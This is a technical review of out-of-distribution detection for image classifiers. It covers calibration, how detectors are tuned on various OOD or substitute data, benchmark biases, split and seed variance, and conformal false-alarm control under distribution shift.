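Images of unfamiliar classes are a more extreme case, because every answer the classifier can give is wrong. A calibrated confidence would be 0%, but with ten classes the largest softmax probability can't be below 10%, so no temperature can calibrate the classifier on these images. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) concludes that correcting a trained classifier's probabilities improves calibration on ID data but does not by itself make the classifier robust on OOD data.

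Heiss and colleagues describe one reason for this. In many common networks, the logits grow roughly in proportion to the distance from the training data, so the confidence approaches 100% for very unusual inputs. In the two-class example, a temperature of 1.82 means only that the logits must differ by 1.82 times as much to give the same confidence. JUCAL's $c_2$ can counteract this growth if the networks in the ensemble disagree more as the distance increases. Heiss and colleagues illustrate the effect on small synthetic problems, but their text results come from ordinary test data.

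The digit network's response to noise showed that an overconfident classifier can still be a good detector. With its sign reversed, the largest probability after temperature scaling is an OOD score. With two classes, temperature scaling can't change this score's AUROC, because the largest probability increases with the gap between the two logits both before and after scaling, so the inputs keep the same ranking.

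With more classes, the ranking can change. Suppose a ten-class network gives image A one close rival, with a logit 1 below the top, and eight others so far below that they hardly matter. For image B, all nine rivals are 3.5 below the top:

| | Top probability at $T = 1$ | Top probability at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Image A, one close rival | 73% | 62% |
| Image B, nine distant rivals | 79% | 39% |

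Image A looks more unusual before the correction, and image B looks more unusual after it. Whether this change in ranking helps depends on whether A's or B's pattern is more common among OOD images, which fitting a temperature to ID labels doesn't take into account. ODIN's users, by contrast, choose its temperature on OOD data. In the OpenOOD results that Novello and colleagues recalculated, temperature scaling barely changed the AUROC on the CIFAR-10 benchmark.

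Perfect calibration can make detection impossible. Heiss and colleagues give the example of replacing every top probability with the classifier's overall accuracy, which brings the ECE on ID data to zero without changing any predicted class. But every input, ID or OOD, then gets the same score, so the AUROC is 50%.

The lesson about training data also applies to thresholds. Reusing tuning data is less safe for thresholds than for temperatures, because all the calibration samples help determine a temperature, whereas a threshold for a very low false alarm rate depends on only a few extreme scores.

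An engineer can therefore fit a temperature-scaled detector's temperature on the tuning set, then set the threshold on separate ID samples. An inaccurate temperature would not then cause extra false alarms, but a very low one could make the detector useless, because many top probabilities would round to exactly 1 and those inputs would all get the same score.

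## Which out-of-distribution samples may be used to tune a detector?

A researcher may tune a detector on OOD samples if they come from a different source than the OOD samples in the test. Otherwise, the test measures only how well the detector recognises a kind of OOD data the researcher already had. Suitable OOD samples can be hard to find, so researchers have also tried substitutes, including random noise, altered ID images and classes left out of training. None of these works best for every detector.

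### Why ID data cannot fix every parameter

An engineer can fit a temperature to ID labels, but many detector parameters have no such target. Suppose a detector combines two measurements of an image, $A$ for its textures and $B$ for its shapes:

$$S(x) = w_A A(x) + w_B B(x), \qquad w_A^2 + w_B^2 = 1$$

If $A$ and $B$ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution on ID images, then $S$ also follows a standard normal distribution, whatever the weights. A threshold of 1.64 then always gives 5% false alarms, so the ID images provide no basis for choosing the weights.

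OOD images do provide a reason, but it depends on the dataset. Suppose one OOD dataset has strange textures, which raise $A$ by 3, and another has unfamiliar shapes, which raise $B$ by 3:

| Weights | Strange textures: AUROC | Strange textures: detection rate | Unfamiliar shapes: AUROC | Unfamiliar shapes: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on $A$ | 98.3% | 91% | 50% | 5% |
| Equal | 93.3% | 68% | 93.3% | 68% |
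| All on $B$ | 50% | 5% | 98.3% | 91% |

A researcher who tunes on the texture dataset will put all the weight on $A$ and report an AUROC of 98.3%, even if the test uses other images from the same dataset. The detector is useless on the other dataset, although its false alarm rate is still 5% because the threshold comes from ID data.

### Tuning on the target dataset

ODIN has two such parameters. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$, then changes every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that makes the image look more typical:

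$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x S(x)\big)$$

Here $S$ is the negative log of the top probability at temperature $T$. The change tends to lower scores more for ID images than for OOD images, which widens the gap between them.

In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) set aside 1,000 images from each OOD test dataset to tune their detector. They tried ten temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$, kept the pair with the lowest FPR95 on those images, and tested on the rest. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped Tiny ImageNet images as OOD data, the FPR95 fell from 34.7% with the plain softmax score to 4.3% with the tuned detector.

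Choosing the best of 210 settings on 1,000 images exaggerates the result only slightly, because an FPR95 of 10% measured on that many images has a standard error of about one percentage point. Knowing which OOD dataset the test will use gives a bigger advantage.

Liang and colleagues write that the choice of tuning dataset "appears to be unimportant". To check, they tuned on each of seven OOD datasets and tested on the others. For the DenseNet, six of the seven led to the same settings, so the results were identical. The seventh, cropped images from LSUN, led to $\varepsilon = 0$. These are the FPR95 values:

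| Test dataset | Plain softmax score | ODIN tuned on any of the other six | ODIN tuned on cropped LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% | 6.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 40.7% | 7.5% | 14.9% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 13.8% | 8.1% |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6% | 4.8% | 10.4% |
| iSUN, resized | 37.2% | 6.3% | 12.6% |

ODIN beat the softmax score with either setting, but tuning on the wrong dataset roughly doubled its FPR95 on resized images. The cropped and resized LSUN images come from the same photographs, so the best setting depended on how the images were prepared as well as what they showed.

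The Mahalanobis detector has more parameters to tune. Lee and colleagues compute a score $S_\ell$ at several layers of the network and take their weighted sum, $S(x) = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell S_\ell(x)$. They fit the weights $\alpha_\ell$ by logistic regression on ID images and images from the OOD dataset they test on.

They also tried tuning without OOD images, on ID images altered by the fast gradient sign method. This method changes each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. The detection rates at 5% false alarms show how much this mattered:

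| Network, ID dataset and OOD dataset | Softmax score, untuned | ODIN, tuned on target | ODIN, tuned on altered ID images | Mahalanobis, tuned on target | Mahalanobis, tuned on altered ID images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10, LSUN | 66.6% | 96.2% | 92.9% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100, SVHN | 26.7% | 70.6% | 39.8% | 82.5% | 62.2% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10, SVHN | 32.5% | 86.6% | 40.3% | 96.4% | 75.8% |
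| ResNet, CIFAR-100, SVHN | 20.3% | 62.7% | 12.2% | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100, LSUN | 18.8% | 45.6% | 31.6% | 90.9% | 56.6% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that their detector maintains its performance without OOD tuning data, which is true for many of their pairs but not for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, ODIN did worse than the untuned softmax score.

Haroush and colleagues suspected that poor covariance estimates caused the 56.6% detection rate. But in the last row, the detector reached 90.9% with weights tuned on LSUN images, so poor covariance estimates can't be the whole explanation.

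### Tuning on ID data only

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, object that the space of possible OOD images is too large for any tuning set to cover, so the choice of set can bias the detector. They therefore choose ODIN's $\varepsilon$ using only ID validation images, taking the value that makes those images look most typical:

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\min_{\varepsilon} \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{ID validation set}} S(\tilde{x})$$

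The procedure tests six values instead of 21, fixes the temperature at 1,000 and gives every layer of the Mahalanobis detector the same weight. It relies on the untested assumption that a change that strongly affects ID images will affect OOD images less.

Their own detector, Generalized ODIN, also replaces the tuned temperature with one that the network learns to compute for each image. Each logit is a fraction, $f_i(x) = h_i(x)/g(x)$, where $i$ is the class and $g$ acts as the temperature. The version below uses the largest $h_i$, with its sign reversed, as the OOD score. These are detection rates at 5% false alarms for DenseNets:

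| ID dataset and OOD dataset | ODIN, tuned on target | ODIN, ID data only | Mahalanobis, tuned on target | Mahalanobis, ID data only | Generalized ODIN, ID data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 86.2% | 48.7% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 96.2% | 59.2% | 97.2% | 91.7% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 70.6% | 35.3% | 82.5% | 43.3% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN | 41.2% | 64.0% | 91.4% | 82.6% | 93.8% |

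Generalized ODIN beat both target-tuned detectors in three of these four cases. The comparison is inexact because Hsu and colleagues copied the target-tuned results from Lee and colleagues, who had trained their own networks. Hsu and colleagues also used the same ID validation images for tuning and testing, although choosing among only six values leaves little room for overfitting.

A detector tuned only on ID data can still do worse than the simplest alternative, the plain softmax score. In another experiment, Hsu and colleagues trained a network on photographs of 173 classes and used photographs of 172 other classes from the same collection as OOD data. The softmax score had an AUROC of 75.1%, compared with 69.9% for ODIN, 69.8% for Generalized ODIN and 53.6% for the Mahalanobis detector.

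### OD-test's third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, accept that researchers will tune on OOD data but require a different OOD dataset for the test. Their scheme, OD-test, has three steps:

1. Train the model on the ID training set.
2. Choose the detector's parameters and threshold using ID validation images and one OOD dataset.
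3. Measure accuracy on ID test images and a second OOD dataset, giving the two groups equal weight.

They repeated this for every compatible combination of seven image datasets and two kinds of random noise, using the noise only as OOD data. The image datasets ranged from handwritten digits to photographs of 96 by 96 pixels. They tested each method on 308 combinations of three datasets and ran more than 10,000 experiments in total. For comparison, they also ran the usual two-dataset test on all 46 possible pairs.

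The clearest failure was an ordinary classifier trained to separate the ID images from the first OOD dataset. It was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the OOD images came from the second dataset (guessing would give 50%). The two-dataset test generally overestimated the most flexible methods by the largest margin, as the example with texture and shape weights would suggest. ODIN did best on the larger and more complex images, but its average accuracy was below 80%.

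Badly placed thresholds could explain part of the drop. OD-test chooses the threshold on the first OOD dataset, so a detector might rank the second dataset's images well and still misclassify many of them. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish this problem from badly chosen parameters.

### Misclassified images and random noise

A separate OOD dataset, as in OD-test and OpenOOD, is the most direct source of tuning samples. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, propose using misclassified ID images instead. A classifier should be unsure about both misclassified and OOD images, and the misclassified ones require no extra data collection. DeVries and Taylor report that misclassified images can replace OOD images for calibrating a detector, which in their work includes choosing its threshold.

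However, a classifier with 95% accuracy provides only about 50 mistakes to tune on per 1,000 held-out images, and it may make none on its training images. In many of these mistakes, the classifier confuses two known classes, such as cats and dogs, whereas an OOD image may resemble no known class. A threshold chosen to separate right answers from wrong ones also doesn't guarantee any particular false alarm rate.

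Random noise images are easier to produce in quantity. Each pixel gets an independent random value, so the images contain no ID objects. But noise may be so easy to detect that many detector settings separate it perfectly from ID images, and the researcher then can't use it to choose among those settings.

### Leaving classes out of training

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, compare noise and altered ID images with a third substitute, classes left out of training. Their method works as follows:

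1. Pick some of the ID classes at random and train a new network on the others.
2. Treat images of the left-out classes as OOD, and sample tuning sets with equal numbers of ID and OOD images.
3. Repeat with other random choices of classes, and find the detector parameters with the highest average AUROC across all these networks.
4. Use those parameters with the original network, which trained on every class.

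The left-out images come from the same collection as the ID images, so they make a hard tuning set. Mondal and colleagues expect settings that work on these hard cases to work on easier ones too.

The second step may be flawed because the algorithm, as written, samples the ID tuning images from the network's training data. If the experiments did this, the tuning could favour settings that separate memorised images from new ones, rather than familiar classes from unfamiliar ones.

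They tested five detectors. The nearest-neighbour score has one parameter, $k$. ReAct also has one, a limit above which it clips the network's activations, and ASH has one that determines how many small activations it removes. VRA has three. It changes each activation $z$ to

$$\text{VRA}(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } z < a \\ z + c & \text{if } a \le z \le b \\ b & \text{if } z > b \end{cases}$$

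The fifth detector, PLF, uses a more general function made of straight segments, with seven parameters. These are some of the AUROC values on OpenOOD's test sets:

| Detector | ID dataset | OOD dataset | Tuned on noise | Tuned on altered ID images | Tuned on left-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 91.52% | 91.52% | 91.58% |
| ASH | CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 80.25% | 79.72% | 82.36% |
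| VRA | CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 71.74% | 89.71% | 88.98% |
| PLF | CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 83.55% | 86.55% | 88.11% |
| PLF | CIFAR-100 | MNIST | 51.75% | 76.61% | 78.71% |
| Nearest neighbours | ImageNet-1K | iNaturalist | 63.79% | 86.37% | 85.99% |
| VRA | ImageNet-1K | Textures | 96.03% | 86.00% | 92.82% |
| PLF | ImageNet-1K | Textures | 95.36% | 90.16% | 90.28% |

The ImageNet-1K rows are for a ResNet-50. The tuning data can change which detector looks better. On Places365, a dataset of scene images, VRA was well behind PLF and ASH after tuning on noise but ahead of both after tuning on left-out classes. Mondal and colleagues found similar reversals when they tuned on different real OOD datasets.

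Left-out classes helped most for detectors with several parameters. On the CIFAR benchmarks, they gave the highest AUROC in 10 of 12 cases each for VRA and PLF. But their lead over altered ID images was often small, and on Places365 altered ID images were slightly better for VRA.

The results for ImageNet-1K are more mixed. According to the paper's text, left-out classes gave the best PLF result for the ResNet-50 on all five OOD datasets, but in the paper's table they did so on only three, and noise was better on Textures and OpenImage-O. Noise may have done so well on Textures because it is a reasonable stand-in for close-up photographs of textures.

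Bad tuning can also hurt a detector with one parameter. The nearest-neighbour score's performance hardly changed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but tuning on noise made it 22 percentage points worse on ImageNet-1K with iNaturalist as OOD data.

Mondal and colleagues also compared their method with the real OOD tuning images that OpenOOD supplies. The benchmark averages its test results over "near" OOD datasets, which resemble the ID data, and "far" ones, which do not:

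| Detector | ID dataset | OOD group | AUROC, OpenOOD's tuning images | AUROC, left-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | CIFAR-10 | near | 90.64% | 90.50% |
| ASH | CIFAR-10 | near | 75.27% | 77.99% |
| VRA | CIFAR-10 | near | 88.91% | 87.40% |
| PLF | CIFAR-10 | near | 89.74% | 86.75% |
| PLF | CIFAR-10 | far | 92.66% | 90.63% |
| PLF | ImageNet-1K | near | 76.82% | 78.08% |
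| PLF | ImageNet-1K | far | 95.27% | 91.90% |

They describe the two as generally comparable. That is true for the nearest-neighbour score, but PLF lost about three points on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, enough to change a published ranking.

The method also requires training many networks. Mondal and colleagues tried several numbers of left-out classes and repeated each with different random choices, which took 50 networks for CIFAR-10, 80 for CIFAR-100, 12 for ImageNet-200 and 30 for ImageNet-1K. They report roughly 30 minutes per experiment on a workstation. At that rate, the 50 CIFAR-10 networks would take 25 hours. Training a ResNet-50 on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet-1K normally takes much longer than 30 minutes on such a machine, so the total time for ImageNet-1K is probably far higher than that rate implies.

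An engineer could save most of this by fixing the number of left-out classes in advance. On ImageNet-200, PLF's average AUROC ranged only from 87.1% to 88.0% as that number varied from 10 to 40. The automatic selection rule chose 10, which gave the lowest average of the four options.

### When tuning and test data overlap

Some of OpenOOD's tuning images come from the same sources as its test images. This overlap can help a detector even if the categories differ, because tuning can adapt it to how a dataset's images were prepared, as ODIN's results on cropped and resized images showed.

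OpenOOD's tuning may have had an unfair advantage, which could explain part of PLF's three-point loss. For CIFAR-10, the tuning images come from Tiny ImageNet, which is also one of the two near-OOD test sets. But PLF also lost two points on the far-OOD datasets, none of which come from Tiny ImageNet, so the shared source is unlikely to be the only cause.

A different kind of overlap occurs when supposedly OOD images show ID classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of several OOD datasets that researchers use with ImageNet-1K, ignoring unclear cases:

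| OOD dataset | Images containing an ImageNet-1K class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole category overlaps, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay" in ImageNet-1K. In other cases, a picture contains an ID object, such as a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures.

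Images with ID objects in an OOD test set make good detectors look bad. A detector that flags every truly OOD image in Species and accepts 95% of the images with ID objects would have an FPR95 of about 54%. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images with ID objects from their Species sample, the FPR95 of a vision transformer classifier fell by 25.6 percentage points with the softmax score and 33.2 with the Mahalanobis score. Those images had therefore made the Mahalanobis detector's lead over the softmax detector look smaller than it was.

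ID objects in an OOD test set can also limit the AUROC. If 41.6% of the images in SSB-hard score like ordinary ID images, a detector that ranks all the others perfectly still reaches only 79.2%. SSB-hard is one of OpenOOD's two near-OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K, and PLF scored 73.8% on it after tuning on left-out classes. If OpenOOD's version has a similar share of ID objects, that result is much closer to the best possible score than it looks.

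If the OOD images in a tuning set contain ID objects, tuning favors settings that flag familiar things as OOD. At a rate of 4.9%, about 86 of OpenOOD's 1,763 tuning images from OpenImage-O would contain ID objects, probably too few to do much harm. Tuning on Places or Species would be riskier. Using left-out classes as OOD samples can cause the same problem, because a photograph from a left-out class may also contain an object from a class the network trained on.

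Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner test set, NINCO, of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. They argue that building a set that is both clean and difficult requires checking by hand, because an automatic filter would already have to solve the detection problem the set is meant to test.

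## How do redrawn splits and unrepresentative calibration data change the results?

When researchers redraw the split between ID training and test images and retrain the classifier, a detector's AUROC can change by more than 20 points. Much of that change may come from the retraining rather than the split. A detector's threshold gives the intended false alarm rate only if the samples used to calibrate it resemble the ID inputs the detector will receive in use.

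### Ten splits and ten networks

Most benchmarks keep a dataset's official split, so published results rarely show how much they depend on it. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) pooled the training and test images of CIFAR-10 and split them again ten times in the original proportions, then did the same with CIFAR-100. For each split, they trained a new classifier, a ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a smaller MobileNet for CIFAR-100, and tested seven detectors on it.

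Classification accuracy hardly changed across splits, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100. AUROC varied far more. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, every detector's AUROC differed by more than ten points between its best and worst splits. Four of the seven detectors ranked first in at least one split, and the Mahalanobis score ranked first in one split and last in another.

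In a separate experiment, they changed only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest AUROC over ten runs, in percentage points, with SVHN as OOD data:

| Detector | CIFAR-100, ten splits | CIFAR-100, ten seeds | CIFAR-10, ten splits | CIFAR-10, ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 12.8 | 23.0 | 11.7 | 50.0 |
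| Mahalanobis | 22.2 | 20.4 | 5.3 | 23.0 |
| Local outlier factor, cosine distance | 10.5 | 10.2 | 16.0 | 22.4 |
| Local outlier factor, Euclidean distance | 19.3 | 11.5 | 13.9 | 27.8 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 22.8 | 15.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| Largest logit | 22.7 | 17.4 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| Energy score | 22.6 | 18.0 | 8.8 | 4.8 |

The local outlier factor compares the density of training features around an image with the density around its neighbours. The energy score is a smoothed version of the largest logit.

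On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour score ranked first with one seed and last with another. The choice of OOD test images mattered much less. When Szyc and colleagues kept the network fixed and drew 100 random samples of 10,000 OOD images, no detector's AUROC varied by more than 1.5 points.

The split experiment can't separate the effect of the split from retraining noise, because each new split also meant a new network, and different training images lead to different weights even with a fixed seed. For the four detectors that use distances between features, changing the seed on CIFAR-10 had a larger effect than changing the split, so retraining noise could account for their whole split effect. The three scores computed from logits varied more across splits than across seeds, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of a range. The two sets of ResNets also differed in other ways, since they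 averaged 94.4% accuracy in the split runs and 92.7% in the seed runs.

With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the largest logit's detection rate at 5% false alarms varied by 2.3 points across seeds and by 53.7 points across splits, according to the supplement by Szyc and colleagues. That difference is too large to dismiss as imprecision. However, any two of the redrawn training sets share about five sixths of their images, so it would be surprising if the split alone caused it. Something else may have differed between those runs.

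To separate the effect of the split from that of the training seed, a researcher could train with several seeds on each split and compare the variation within splits with the variation between them. An engineer with a finished detector can keep the network and redraw only the division of the held-out ID images into calibration and test sets. This shows how much the threshold depends on the draw, without retraining.

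Changing the training method also reorders detectors. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The interaction between network and detector explained another 21%, meaning that a detector's advantage depended on the network. Neither the network nor the detector alone explained as much.

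SCALE had the best average rank of any detector, at only about fifth place. Krumpl and colleagues did not redraw any splits, but their results are another reason not to generalise from a lead of a few points on a single network. Classification accuracy is little help in predicting the problem. Among networks at least as accurate as the standard ResNet-50, higher accuracy went with a slightly lower AUROC.

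### Cross-validation with unfamiliar classes

Cross-validation makes a result less dependent on one split, but the ordinary version fails for detectors that train on some OOD images, a technique called outlier exposure. Images of the same OOD class would end up in both the training and test folds, so the class would no longer be unfamiliar. The *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* avoids this with Dual Cross-Validation, which splits ID data by sample and OOD data by class. With five folds, CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, it works as follows:

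1. Put a fifth of the images from every CIFAR-10 class in each fold.
2. Add 20 whole CIFAR-100 classes to each fold.
3. Train on four folds, which contain 80 OOD classes.
4. Test on the remaining fold, which contains new images of the ten ID classes and 20 OOD classes that were absent from training.
5. Repeat until each fold has served as the test set.

When a dataset groups its classes into broader categories, the method takes OOD classes from every category, because a husky is harder to tell from other dogs than a bird is. It also spreads each ID subclass over all the folds. Otherwise, a network might learn the class "dog" without seeing a Shih Tzu, and the detector might flag Shih Tzus in the test as OOD even though they are ID.

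The paper compares this procedure with a reference based on 100 random splits, using eight detectors and 11 pairs of datasets. In the reference, 19 of the 28 pairs of detectors had significantly different detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate. Over ten runs, cross-validation found these differences 98% of the time.

It also found a difference in 20% of the comparisons where the reference had none. But 15 of those 18 extra differences came from two pairs of detectors whose p-values in the reference were 0.059 and 0.074, just above the 0.05 cut-off. Judging by the 20% alone would therefore understate how well the two procedures agree.

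Splitting by class still leaves the training and test OOD images in the same collection. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and Tiny ImageNet as OOD data, the nearest-neighbour score detected 35% of OOD images when the network had trained only on ID data, and 99.6% when it had also trained on other Tiny ImageNet classes (outlier exposure). Outlier exposure did not help when the OOD images came from CIFAR-10, where the detection rate fell from 18.4% to 17.6%.

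CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images were prepared in the same way, but Tiny ImageNet images were prepared differently, so the network may have learned to recognise how Tiny ImageNet images look rather than what makes a class unfamiliar. As with tuning, testing outlier exposure requires OOD images from another source.

### Duplicates, groups, time and links

A random split makes the calibration and test samples exchangeable with each other, but not necessarily with the inputs the detector receives after deployment. The false alarm rate can therefore be wrong in deployment even if it looked right in testing.

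Near-copies of training images in the calibration set can make the false alarm rate higher than intended. Suppose 10% of the calibration images have near-copies in the training set, which gives them very low OOD scores. A threshold that flags 5% of all the calibration images then flags 5/90, or 5.6%, of those without copies. New images will have no copies in the training set, so their false alarm rate is also 5.6%. If half the calibration images have near-copies, as can happen when someone randomly splits the frames of a video, the rate is 10%. Test images from the same video would hide the error because half of them would have copies too.

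Several scans of one patient, or photographs from one camera, cause a similar problem. If a network has trained on some of a patient's scans, the detector may score the others as more in-distribution than scans of a new patient. Splitting by group avoids this by putting all of a patient's scans in the same set. New patients are then exchangeable with the calibration patients if both come from the same population.

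Splitting by group doesn't make the scans of one patient independent, however. With $n$ calibration scans and $m$ scans per patient, the standard deviation of the actual false alarm rate is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}\,\big(1+(m-1)\rho\big)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between whether the detector flags one scan and whether it flags another scan of the same patient. For 1,000 scans of 50 patients, a 5% target and $\rho = 0.3$, the standard deviation is 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for independent scans. Adding more scans of the same 50 patients would hardly reduce the standard deviation, but adding scans of new patients would.

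An engineer who needs the exact conformal guarantee can pick one scan at random from each calibration patient. The guarantee then covers a randomly chosen scan from a new patient. With 50 calibration patients, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%.

Time order matters if the ID data change gradually. Suppose ID scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean rises by 0.1 each month. A threshold that gives 5% false alarms at the start would give 8.9% after three months and 14.8% after six. Randomly splitting a year of data would hide this increase, because the calibration and test sets would cover the same months.

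It is better to train on the oldest data, calibrate on more recent data and test on the newest. The test then includes some of the drift the detector will face in use. This split shows how quickly the false alarm rate rises and how often the engineer should recalibrate, but it does not restore exchangeability.

Links between samples are harder to handle. In a network of customer accounts, for example, a detector may combine each account's score with those of its neighbours, so one OOD account can raise the scores of ID accounts linked to it. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, note that conformal methods can still give a guarantee if the engineer chooses the calibration and test accounts at random from one graph that was available during training, and if the method does not depend on the order of the accounts. Accounts that join later do not meet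 these conditions.

When each sample is a whole graph, such as a molecule, ordinary held-out calibration works if the graphs are exchangeable. However, some detectors update their reference samples with test graphs during testing. Cai and colleagues point out that this changes the score even if the network stays fixed, so any guarantee has to account for the updates.

### False alarms after a harmless shift

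Whether a shifted input counts as OOD depends on the detector's purpose. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a graph from a known class but a new domain is ID for a detector of new classes and OOD for a detector of new sources. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses full-spectrum tests like OpenOOD's, so it counts shifted inputs from known classes as ID.

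Shifted images of known classes can cause false alarms. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds artistic renderings and corrupted photographs of ImageNet classes to the ID data. This spreads out the ID scores and moves some of them closer to the OOD scores.

A shift can be easy to detect without reducing accuracy much. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies pre-trained models for tabular data. On four of its datasets, the shift reduced accuracy by less than 4.8 points, the paper's threshold for harm, but the nearest-neighbour, Mahalanobis, energy and softmax scores all distinguished shifted from original data with an AUROC of at least 90%.

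An AUROC of 90% would mean many false alarms for an engineer who regards the shifted data as ID. If the scores for the original and shifted data are normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that flags 5% of the original data would flag about 57% of the shifted data.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports false alarm rates directly, but for a detector of adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier. With a 5% target and 5,000 calibration images from CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 5.58% of another 5,000 unaltered images. The gap is within normal variation for sets of this size. The rate stayed close to 5% after mild changes in brightness and contrast, but severe pixelation and random noise caused too many false alarms.

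*USAD* (2026) describes a test that detects adversarial changes by comparing batches of 50 images with 100 reference images. Batches from CIFAR-10.1 could trigger false alarms, even though this newer test set was made to resemble CIFAR-10. The test's scores still distinguished these batches from adversarial ones almost perfectly, so a better threshold was available.

### Recalibrating or reweighting

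The most direct remedy is to collect ID samples from the new setting and reset the threshold. In *A Few Large Shifts*, this brought the false alarm rate back to 4.50–5.36% for all five kinds of shift tested, without retraining. The new samples must be representative and must not include inputs the detector should flag. *USAD* similarly sets its threshold on harmless shifted data, limiting false alarms on CIFAR-10.1 to 1%, 3% or 5%. This protects only against shifts similar to the one used to set the threshold.

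Reweighting is an alternative if the new setting contains the same kinds of input in different proportions. Suppose 80% of the calibration photographs were taken by day and 20% at night. At the chosen threshold, the false alarm rate is 2% by day and 17% at night, or 5% overall. If half the photographs in the new setting are taken at night, the overall rate rises to 9.5%.

To correct this, the engineer gives each calibration image a weight $w_i$, its probability in the new setting divided by its probability in the old one. Here the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 by day and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 at night. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, give the weighted conformal p-value as

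$$p = \frac{w_{\text{new}} + \sum_{i:\,S_i \ge S_{\text{new}}} w_i}{w_{\text{new}} + \sum_i w_i}$$

If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. With the correct weights, it limits the average false alarm rate in the new setting to $\alpha$.

Weighting makes some calibration samples count for less, which reduces the effective sample size. This size is $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, or 640 for the 1,000 calibration photographs in this example. The smallest possible p-value for a night photograph also rises from 0.001 to 0.0025. With more extreme weights, this minimum can become too high for the detector to flag anything.

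Hennhöfer and Preisach avoid this limit by fitting a smooth curve to the weighted scores instead of counting ranks. The resulting p-values can be very small, but they are guaranteed to be valid only as the size of the calibration set approaches infinity.

Reweighting also depends on two assumptions that may be hard to check. First, as Hennhöfer and colleagues emphasise, every kind of new ID input must have had some chance of appearing in the calibration set. If the calibration set has no photographs of snow, no weights can represent snow. Second, the inputs within each kind must stay the same, so the weights above would not correct for a new camera that makes night photographs noisier.

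The engineer usually has to estimate the weights. Hennhöfer and Preisach train a classifier to tell calibration samples from new ones, convert its probabilities into weights and limit the most extreme weights. But if the new batch contains OOD inputs, the classifier could give high weights to the calibration samples that most resemble them, which would make those inputs harder to detect.

### Outliers in the calibration set

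Calibration data collected during deployment can contain unnoticed OOD samples. Suppose a set of 1,000 samples includes 20 outliers, and they have the 20 highest scores. A threshold that flags the top 50 samples catches all 20 outliers but only 30 of the 980 true ID samples. The false alarm rate on new ID inputs is therefore about 3.1% instead of the intended 5%.

The higher threshold also reduces detection. If ID scores follow a standard normal distribution and future OOD inputs score 2 points higher on average, the detection rate falls from 64% to 55%.

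Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general limit. With $n_0$ true ID samples and $n_1$ outliers in the calibration set,

$$\text{false alarm rate} \le \alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,\big(1-\alpha-F_1\big)$$

where $F_1$ is the average share of the outliers that score at or below the threshold. In the example $F_1 = 0$, which again gives 3.1%. If all 20 outliers scored below the threshold instead, $F_1$ would be 1 and the limit would be 5.1%. A small amount of contamination can therefore cost many detections but can barely increase false alarms.

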